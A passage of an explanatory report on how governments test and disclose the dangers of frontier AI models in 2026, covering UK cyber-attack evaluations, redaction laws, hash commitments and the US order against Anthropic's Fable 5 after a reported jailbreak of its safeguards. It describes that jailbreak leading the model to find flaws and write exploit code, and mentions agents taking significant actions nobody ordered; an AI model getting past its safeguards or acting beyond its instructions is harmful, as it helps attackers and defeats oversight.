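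The Associated Press later reported that the centre had indeed stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. Its November 8 article, which Broadband Breakfast carried as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), also cites two former officials who said the White House had asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. There is good evidence that the reports stopped, but the evidence about who stopped them still comes from anonymous sources.

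The centre still published some material. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice it issued with the NSA and CISA on October 16 about preparing for AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. The advice is useful to a company that runs such agents, but the public can't learn from it which models are most likely to misbehave.

By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following the president's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring it money and attention. Others worried that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Publishing the results would help to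 show whether they had, because outsiders could compare them with their own tests.

The intelligence agencies' influence grew further on October 4, when Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other members, including Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton has a background in corporate law and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose their risks to investors. His current job includes protecting intelligence sources and methods, and the group's report should show whether he leans more toward disclosure or secrecy.

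Private auditors may fill part of the gap. On December 3, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a company that pays its auditor may decide how much of the audit to publish.

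### Britain's published tests of Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, within a week of Anthropic's announcement. The simpler of its two kinds of test used hacking puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

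The second kind was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done better and finished that simulation too.

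Because the institute gave the number of attempts, readers can work out how much to trust the result. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The 30% figure is therefore imprecise, but the test does show that the model can do the whole attack. If the true rate is roughly 30% and an attacker can try five times, the chance of at least one success is about 83%, because all five attempts fail only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

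The institute also published the main weakness of its test. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a real company, someone might have noticed the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out. The institute therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

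The institute published its finding but withheld its method, so a criminal who read all this would not learn how to get access to Mythos Preview, what instructions the testers gave it or which flaws it used. He would learn that the model was worth stealing, but Anthropic's own announcement had already made that obvious.

Some American tests may still have to be secret. The British institute built its own network for the simulation, whereas the NSA may test models against copies of real military systems. But an agency that runs realistic tests in secret can also run artificial ones and publish those. Conner's question about foreign governments matters here because, if the private framework stops American companies from sharing unreleased models with the British government, the public could lose its best source of official results even if no American official classifies anything.

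### Redaction rules in AI laws

Several AI laws make companies publish safety documents and let them black out parts. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They may black out whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

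SB 53 also sensibly requires a company that removes information to describe what kind it was and why it was removed, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. A reader learns much more from "We removed two paragraphs describing an input that defeats our safeguards, because we have not repaired the flaw" than from a blacked-out passage. An investigator can also check that description against the original.

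The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 gave officials more access. Companies would publish a redacted safety protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could read the full version, except for anything federal law required the company to withhold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

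The European Union relies more on its own officials. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can demand the developer's documents and test the model, and the act requires Commission staff to protect trade secrets and security information. The accompanying code of practice asks developers to publish summaries of their safety reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

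These thresholds are crude because the amount of computing used to train a model only roughly indicates how well it can hack. Still, a developer can calculate that amount before training begins, and any critic can argue that a threshold is too high or too low, whereas nobody outside a small circle can dispute the NSA's threshold.

A bigger limitation of the redaction rules is that they bind companies but not the governments that test their models. The NSA can classify a pass mark without giving the kind of explanation that a developer in California must give for blacking out a paragraph. Congress could extend this requirement to federal testing agencies. The NSA might then write that it had withheld 100 tasks because developers could train on them, and that it would publish the tasks once it had replaced them.

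### Warnings about undisclosed flaws

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a joint cyber warning on June 22, 2026. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued another, announcing that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies did not identify the weaknesses, and an official declined to name the companies.

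This was a fairly good warning despite what it left out. The agencies included the important caveat that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

But outsiders could not judge how serious the discoveries were. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, called the NSA's statement "not business as usual" in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, while another specialist thought the government was not issuing a dire warning. The agencies may have had no better option, because a good mathematician could work out where to look from the name of the weak system alone. But this secrecy means outsiders cannot check the claim for months or years, and someone could quietly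 change the evidence before it is released.

### Hash commitments

A hash commitment prevents that kind of change. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an arbitrary document from its string, or to find two documents with the same string.

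Suppose a tester discovers that a certain electronic lock opens when someone enters 0000 twice.

1. She writes down the finding and adds a long random number to the end.
2. She calculates the hash of the whole text and publishes it with the date. Burglars learn nothing from it.
3. She tells the manufacturer privately, and the manufacturer repairs the lock.
4. She publishes the original text, including the random number. Anyone can calculate its hash and see that it matches the one she published earlier.

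She needs the random number because people can guess short secrets. If her text contained only a four-digit code, a burglar could calculate the hashes of all 10,000 possible codes in less than a second and look for the match.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found had not yet been fixed. It published hashes of its documents on some of them and promised to replace each hash with the document once the disclosure process for that flaw was complete.

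When such a document is published and matches its hash, readers know that it existed in April and has not changed since. Specialists still have to read it to judge whether the flaw is real and serious, whether the model found it without much human help, and whether the company's other claims are true. If the document is never published, readers can learn nothing from the hash.

A dishonest tester can also cheat by publishing several commitments. She could commit to one report saying that a model is dangerous and another saying that it is safe, then reveal whichever later suits her. To prevent this, testers should state at the start how many documents they have committed to and what question each one addresses, and agree to reveal them all by a fixed date. An independent person who has read the documents could confirm that they match this description.

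Governments could use the same method for classified assessments. An agency could hash each paragraph separately, with a different random number for each, so that it could later release a dissent without releasing a paragraph about an informant. If the CIA had done this with its 2002 estimate on Iraq, readers of the excerpts released in 2003 could have confirmed that nobody had rewritten them. The hashes would not have made the estimate's caveats public before the war.

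An official who restricts an AI model could publish a hash of the test record on the day she issues the order. The record would include the inputs, the model's answers and the number of failed attempts. She could still be wrong about the danger, but if the company objected, she could not present later, better tests as the evidence she had relied on.

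## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days. In that time officials made several claims about the danger but published no evidence for them.

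### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few approved organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version, and it came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch, together with the US government, UK AISI and private testers. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objected.

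Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March, and the government and the company had also quarrelled over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

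That week, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did that day, adding that he worried about every leading model, not only Anthropic's. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but what they said is not public.

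Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without offering details. The Decoder places the 90-minute deadline after the formal letter, but Axios, like Herrera and Nolan, places it before. Both sides may be partly right about the morning, since officials could have discussed a jailbreak for hours without calling it a threat to national security.

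The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

### What Lutnick wrote

The department did not publish the letter, but reporters obtained copies. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes its main sentence, which said Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This was an is-informed letter, which binds one company without a published rule. It also covered deemed exports, so foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices could not use the models they had helped build. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply for a licence, and wrote that the requirement would last until further notice.

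According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on the legal news site Mondaq, Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the 2018 export control act lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), confirmed that Lutnick had noted this risk. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

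Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts to support it. Bloomberg found that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had to infer from conversations that the problem was a jailbreak. Like Nvidia in 2025, it could not disprove a risk of diversion.

### The explanations that circulated

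Over the following weekend, officials and unnamed sources gave several explanations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, posted the only detailed one under his own name. He wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a third explanation, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

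| Explanation | Who gave it | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Lutnick, in the letter | That he cited it; officials published no evidence |
| A jailbreak of Fable 5 | Sacks, by name; Anthropic, as its understanding | Anthropic confirmed the bypass and Amazon's report on June 30, but called the bypass minor |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed person, to Albergotti | Nothing; Anthropic says that officials never raised it |
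| Anthropic's conduct | Sacks, by name; unnamed officials | That Amodei called the bypass narrow, by several accounts; his refusal to fix it rests on Sacks's word |

The claim about China would, if true, be the strongest justification for the order, but it has the least support. It also changed as it spread. Albergotti's source said that the group had accessed Mythos, but Nolan describes the report as saying that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. If the group instead got in through a Glasswing partner's account, repairing Fable's safeguards would not address the problem.

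Many people suspected a fifth explanation, that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Sacks denied this. But Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic, posted during the dispute that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026). Senator Angus King said the administration's open antipathy to the company made him sceptical, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. Two months later a federal judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism in the Pentagon dispute. That ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it concerned a different decision by different officials.

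### The two sides' arguments

The government's strongest point is that some harm cannot be undone. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing the model the next day doesn't restore the patients' records. A foreign laboratory could also distill the model, which means training a copy on its answers to many questions. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public. The safeguards made Fable acceptable to release, and someone had got past them.

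Officials also say they tried persuasion first. They told Politico that the export controls were a last resort, and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, "this would have never happened". That is a fair argument for a quick, temporary withdrawal, but it doesn't explain the silence afterwards, because the immediate emergency was over once Anthropic switched the models off.

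Anthropic answered that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had found a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said the software flaws in the report were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking help. The company argued that every model on the market has narrow weaknesses, so recalling one for this reason would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

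The comparison with other models matters most, and that weekend the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She was the best available source because she assessed the report itself under her own name, although she had reviewed it at Anthropic's request.

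On Sunday, June 14, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had more than 80 signatures that day and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. They argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Most of them had presumably not read Amazon's report, so the letter is good evidence of what specialists thought of the policy but weaker evidence of what Amazon had found.

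Each side had a lot to gain from being believed. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed for a stock market listing, so an official finding that its best model was unsafe would have been very expensive. The administration had publicly attacked the company for months and was fighting it in court. Many of the letter's signatories work for companies that use or sell AI security tools. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. With that much at stake, it had good reason to keep quiet about a trivial flaw, so its warning deserved to be taken seriously, although Jassy may not have expected it to lead to a shutdown.

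### Any dangerous capability, or only an added one

The two sides seemed to be applying different standards, so a better source could not have settled the argument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a capability-based standard, under which a government restricts any model that can do a certain dangerous thing, from an incremental-risk standard, under which it restricts a model only if the model materially expands what an adversary can already do.

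Suppose testers give a jailbroken model ten programs, each with a hidden security flaw, and it finds six. If finding such flaws counts as a dangerous capability, that result is enough under the capability-based standard. Under the incremental-risk standard, the testers also have to give the same ten programs to rival models. If the rivals find the same six flaws, restricting the first model takes almost nothing away from an attacker. If they find only two of the six, the jailbroken model gives an attacker four flaws that the rivals missed. A test report on the first model alone can therefore justify an order under the capability-based standard but provide very little support for one under the incremental-risk standard.

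Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both standards. Restricting something available everywhere hurts American companies and their allies and barely slows a determined enemy, but a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act after it has spread. He adds that the capability-based standard is much easier to administer, since the other requires officials to know what every rival model in the world can do. That could draw agencies towards this broader standard even if it is the wrong one. CAISI had the staff to run the tests, but no agency had published a rule on which results lead to which restrictions.

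The incremental-risk standard is better for a model that its developer can still withdraw if the comparison shows it adds too much risk. The case for acting early is stronger for published model weights, which can't be withdrawn.

The officials' remarks make it hard to say which standard they used. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level that Mythos had set. This sounds like a claim about added risk, but the official was comparing the full capabilities of Mythos and its rivals, while Anthropic was comparing only the answers that Amazon had obtained.

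Even if rival models could produce the output that Amazon's technique was shown to obtain, the technique might also have unlocked more dangerous output. Anthropic later said that it could not, because the company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the technique had only reached into that margin. Outsiders could not test this claim in June. They would have needed to know how many kinds of request the technique unlocked, how often it worked, and whether it ever produced something that rival models could not.

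Evidence about China would have had to come from access records and intelligence reports, because testing Mythos could not show whether a foreign group had used it.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal dispute did not depend on secret evidence. Congress and the Commerce Department designed export controls for transfers of a particular thing from one party to another. But someone who uses Fable types a question and reads an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. Hoefer asks whether the company is then exporting the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself.

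Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq raises three difficulties.

- Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item. Lutnick did not say for which item Fable or Mythos was necessary.
- The department's export bureau, BIS, had long advised that remote access is not an export. Its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this power, was still before Congress.
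- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner in the world, including citizens of close allies.

The lawyers don't think the government's position is hopeless. They accept that the models' reported hacking skills give the fear about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. They also suggest a narrower reading, in which the bureau was trying to control the dangerous answers a model could give, not claiming power over AI models in general. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He also doubted it would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts in earlier cases had treated published computer code as speech.

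Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about much of this in a June 18 letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In twelve questions, they asked about the factual basis for the risk, who had tested the models, whether other models could do the same, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 act requires before officials single out an emerging technology. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. No reply appears to be public.

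The department gave a partial answer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process used for licences (S&P Global, 2026). This may be right for the regulation on military intelligence, but it doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about the 2018 act, Lutnick's other source of authority.

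Anthropic chose to comply with the order and negotiate. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, which probably removed most of the reason for a judge to rule on the suit.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that first weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. The talks had stalled by the next day. According to press accounts, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

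On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not cover Fable 5. The department therefore first allowed approved users to access the version with fewer safeguards, while still keeping the better protected version from the public. This sequence makes sense if officials mainly cared about who had access. Because Mythos 5 users hardly needed a jailbreak, it fits less well with the idea that the jailbreak was the whole problem.

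The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic published far more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), confirming that the order had followed Amazon's report. Amazon's technique had led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

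Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If these results are right, Amazon's demonstration did not show any added risk, and American export controls could hardly have kept China from a capability that a Chinese model already had.

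To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It did not publish the number of attempts. At a 1% failure rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests.

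Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may have been the most valuable evidence in the dispute, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. If its testers found even the old safeguards strong, the case for a shutdown was weaker than officials had implied. But the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the findings. White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments around the time Fable came out.

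Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a large amount of computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much these promises contributed to the decision. The department may have concluded that the danger was gone, or it may have accepted a bargain.

In his July testimony, Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Lutnick signed the letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so officials either tested the jailbreak very quickly or relied on work from before the launch. If they relied on earlier work, they presumably knew of the risk when they let the release go ahead.

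### What the order cost

Anthropic's customers, including security teams that were using the product to find flaws before attackers did, lost access to it overnight. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". On June 26 another AI developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. The order against Anthropic had made such requests difficult to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they ignored the voluntary process.

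Amazon reported a flaw to Anthropic and then mentioned it to the government, which led to a shutdown that damaged Amazon's own investment. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with officials in future.

Allies lost access without warning. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. A University of Surrey paper on the episode advises governments to negotiate guaranteed access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.

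UK AISI was presumably cut off as well, because the order made no exception for allied governments and Anthropic's shutdown applied to all users. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it probably couldn't examine the jailbreak on the live model during the weeks when an independent opinion would have been most useful. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute access for testing beforehand, although similar American organisations had it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called it "just the start of what is to come". Nobody has shown that the June order led Anthropic to withhold access.

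The benefits are harder to estimate because officials have not described any attack that the order prevented. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy undercuts safety and governance around the world.

### What officials could have released, and when

The shutdown made it easier than usual for the Commerce Department to disclose its evidence safely. After 10 p.m. on June 12, no customer could use Fable, so details of the jailbreak were of little use against it until it returned. The department would still have had to withhold the exact inputs, which might have worked on other companies' models or on Fable after its return, along with any intelligence source and perhaps the names of some Glasswing partners.

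Within 24 hours, by Saturday evening, she could have published five things:

1. The letter itself. Reporters were quoting it within three days, and nothing they quoted would help an attacker.
2. The finding. A company had got past Fable's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and written exploit code for one. Anthropic published this on June 30, before Fable was back online.
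3. The limits of the evidence, including how many attempts the testers had made and whether anyone had tried the same tasks on rival models. "We have not yet tested other models" would have been an acceptable answer on the first day.
4. The standard. Readers needed to know whether the department objected to the capability itself or believed that Fable added to what attackers already had.
5. A review date, perhaps two weeks away, on which the order would lapse unless the department renewed it with reasons.

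The claim about China is more difficult, because confirming any intelligence the department had might have warned the group that someone was watching. And if officials deny such reports whenever they are false, people will take any later silence as confirmation. But Albergotti had already published the suspicion on Saturday, so silence protected less than usual. The official could at least have said whether the order would stand on the jailbreak alone. If it would, nobody outside government needed the intelligence to judge the order.

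She should have given Anthropic much more, and in writing, because the company had to make the repair. She could also have published a hash of the test record that evening.

The department could have published a comparison within a week, by June 19. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already confirmed other models had the same abilities, so CAISI could probably have run its own comparison in a few days. A short table could have given each model, the number of attempts and the number of flaws found, without the inputs or the names of the vulnerable programs. A reviewer chosen by neither Anthropic nor the White House could have read Amazon's report, as Moussouris did, and said publicly whether the table was a fair test of it.

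The official could also have scored the jailbreak. In its June 30 post, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- How far does the jailbreak take someone beyond the tools that already exist?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else discover the technique?

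The companies writing this scale would be judged by it, so a government should be careful about adopting it unchanged. Still, an official can publish four scores without revealing how a jailbreak works. Anthropic's results would give Amazon's technique a very low score on the first question. If CAISI had found the same by June 19, the department would have had to lift the order about eleven days earlier or give another reason for keeping it.

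She could also have answered most of the lawmakers' letter that week. Nine of the twelve questions concern legal powers, dates, conditions for lifting the order and who makes the decision, and answering them would not help a hacker. The two on testing needed only the comparison table and the names of the testers. Only the question about foreign military intelligence was likely to need the classified meeting the lawmakers had offered.

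After June 30 the new classifier was blocking the technique, which removed the main technical reason for secrecy. The department could have released CAISI's reports on the old and new safeguards, including the number of attempts and failures for each and any disagreement among the testers. Other developers would have needed a few weeks to check their own models, after which officials could have described the general type of jailbreak and released the test record for comparison with the hash. They could have withheld any exact inputs that still worked elsewhere and set a date to review them.

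By the end of September, 90 days after the order was lifted, the department could have added a declassified summary of what it knew about Chinese access, with a confidence level. If the suspicion had not been confirmed, one sentence saying so would have been enough.

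## Legislators with access to secrets

The Commerce Department never published its evidence against Fable and Mythos. But on June 11, 2026, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner disclosed a secret finding about Mythos at a public hearing. Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner wanted the government to test powerful models before companies release them, and the finding, if true, was a strong argument for that.

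Many democracies rely on elected legislators to check secret evidence that voters can't read. Warner's remark shows what can go wrong when a legislator tells the public about a secret and nobody else is free to correct him.

### How Warner's claim spread

The Economist quoted Warner in an article about the ban on Mythos. Within days, people on social media had turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* made the claim in its headline and disclosed only in the text below that no agency had confirmed it. On June 21 Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said on X that it would be a mistake to take Warner literally and that he should have added caveats. Joshi thought the result must have depended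 on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, though this seems to have been his own inference.

Two days later an unnamed US official gave a milder account in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, during an authorised test that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran through Project Glasswing, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

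Finding a vulnerability in a network is very different from breaking in. An attacker still has to reach the flaw, exploit it and get past any defenses inside. A model could find fifty flaws in a network and be unable to use any of them from outside.

The correction was also misreported. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* presented it as confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems within hours. Neither man had said this; the claim combines Warner's "almost all" with the official's "vulnerabilities".

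Much of the story remains unconfirmed:

- which systems the testers chose, and how many
- which version of Mythos they used
- whether the model started inside the network or had to get in first
- whether it exploited any of the flaws, and how much the human testers helped
- how long a skilled human team would have needed

The official may well be right, but he was anonymous and gave no figures, so his correction is as hard to check as the original claim. Rudd may have simplified the result, Warner may have remembered it as more dramatic than it was, or the official may have been playing down an embarrassment. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The agency had good reason not to say which systems were weak, but it was already known to run such tests. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* recounts how reporters revealed in the spring that the agency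 was using Mythos to scan its own networks. Saying whether the model had broken in or only found weaknesses would probably have told attackers little.

The test may also have become difficult to repeat. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic.

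Warner still did the public a service, because people could now ask what the test had found. But he gave them one sentence from a private conversation, with no numbers or caveats, and his committee did not publish a fuller account that the NSA had checked for secrets.

### Who in Congress learns what

Congress set up its two intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church exposed CIA assassination plots and spying on Americans. The law requires the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Winning an election gives members access, so they don't need security clearances, but their staff do. Most other legislators depend on occasional briefings or on what the committees agree to show them.

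For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit briefings to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Presidents have also used such limited briefings for other secrets, including the warrantless surveillance programme that George W. Bush authorised after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

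Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, learned about that programme in a briefing in July 2003. He was not allowed to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which the public saw only after the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005. The briefing allowed the administration to say that it had informed Congress, even though Rockefeller could do almost nothing with the information.

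Since Congress tightened the rules in 2010, a president who limits a covert-action briefing to eight senior politicians must record the reasons in writing and give the other members of the intelligence committees at least a general description. That helps with an ordinary spy operation, but a general description of an AI model test is nearly useless. Even a full briefing for the eight would leave out the people most likely to notice that the test was badly designed.

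### Releasing a secret over the president's objection

The resolution that created the Senate committee also gave it a way to publish classified information.

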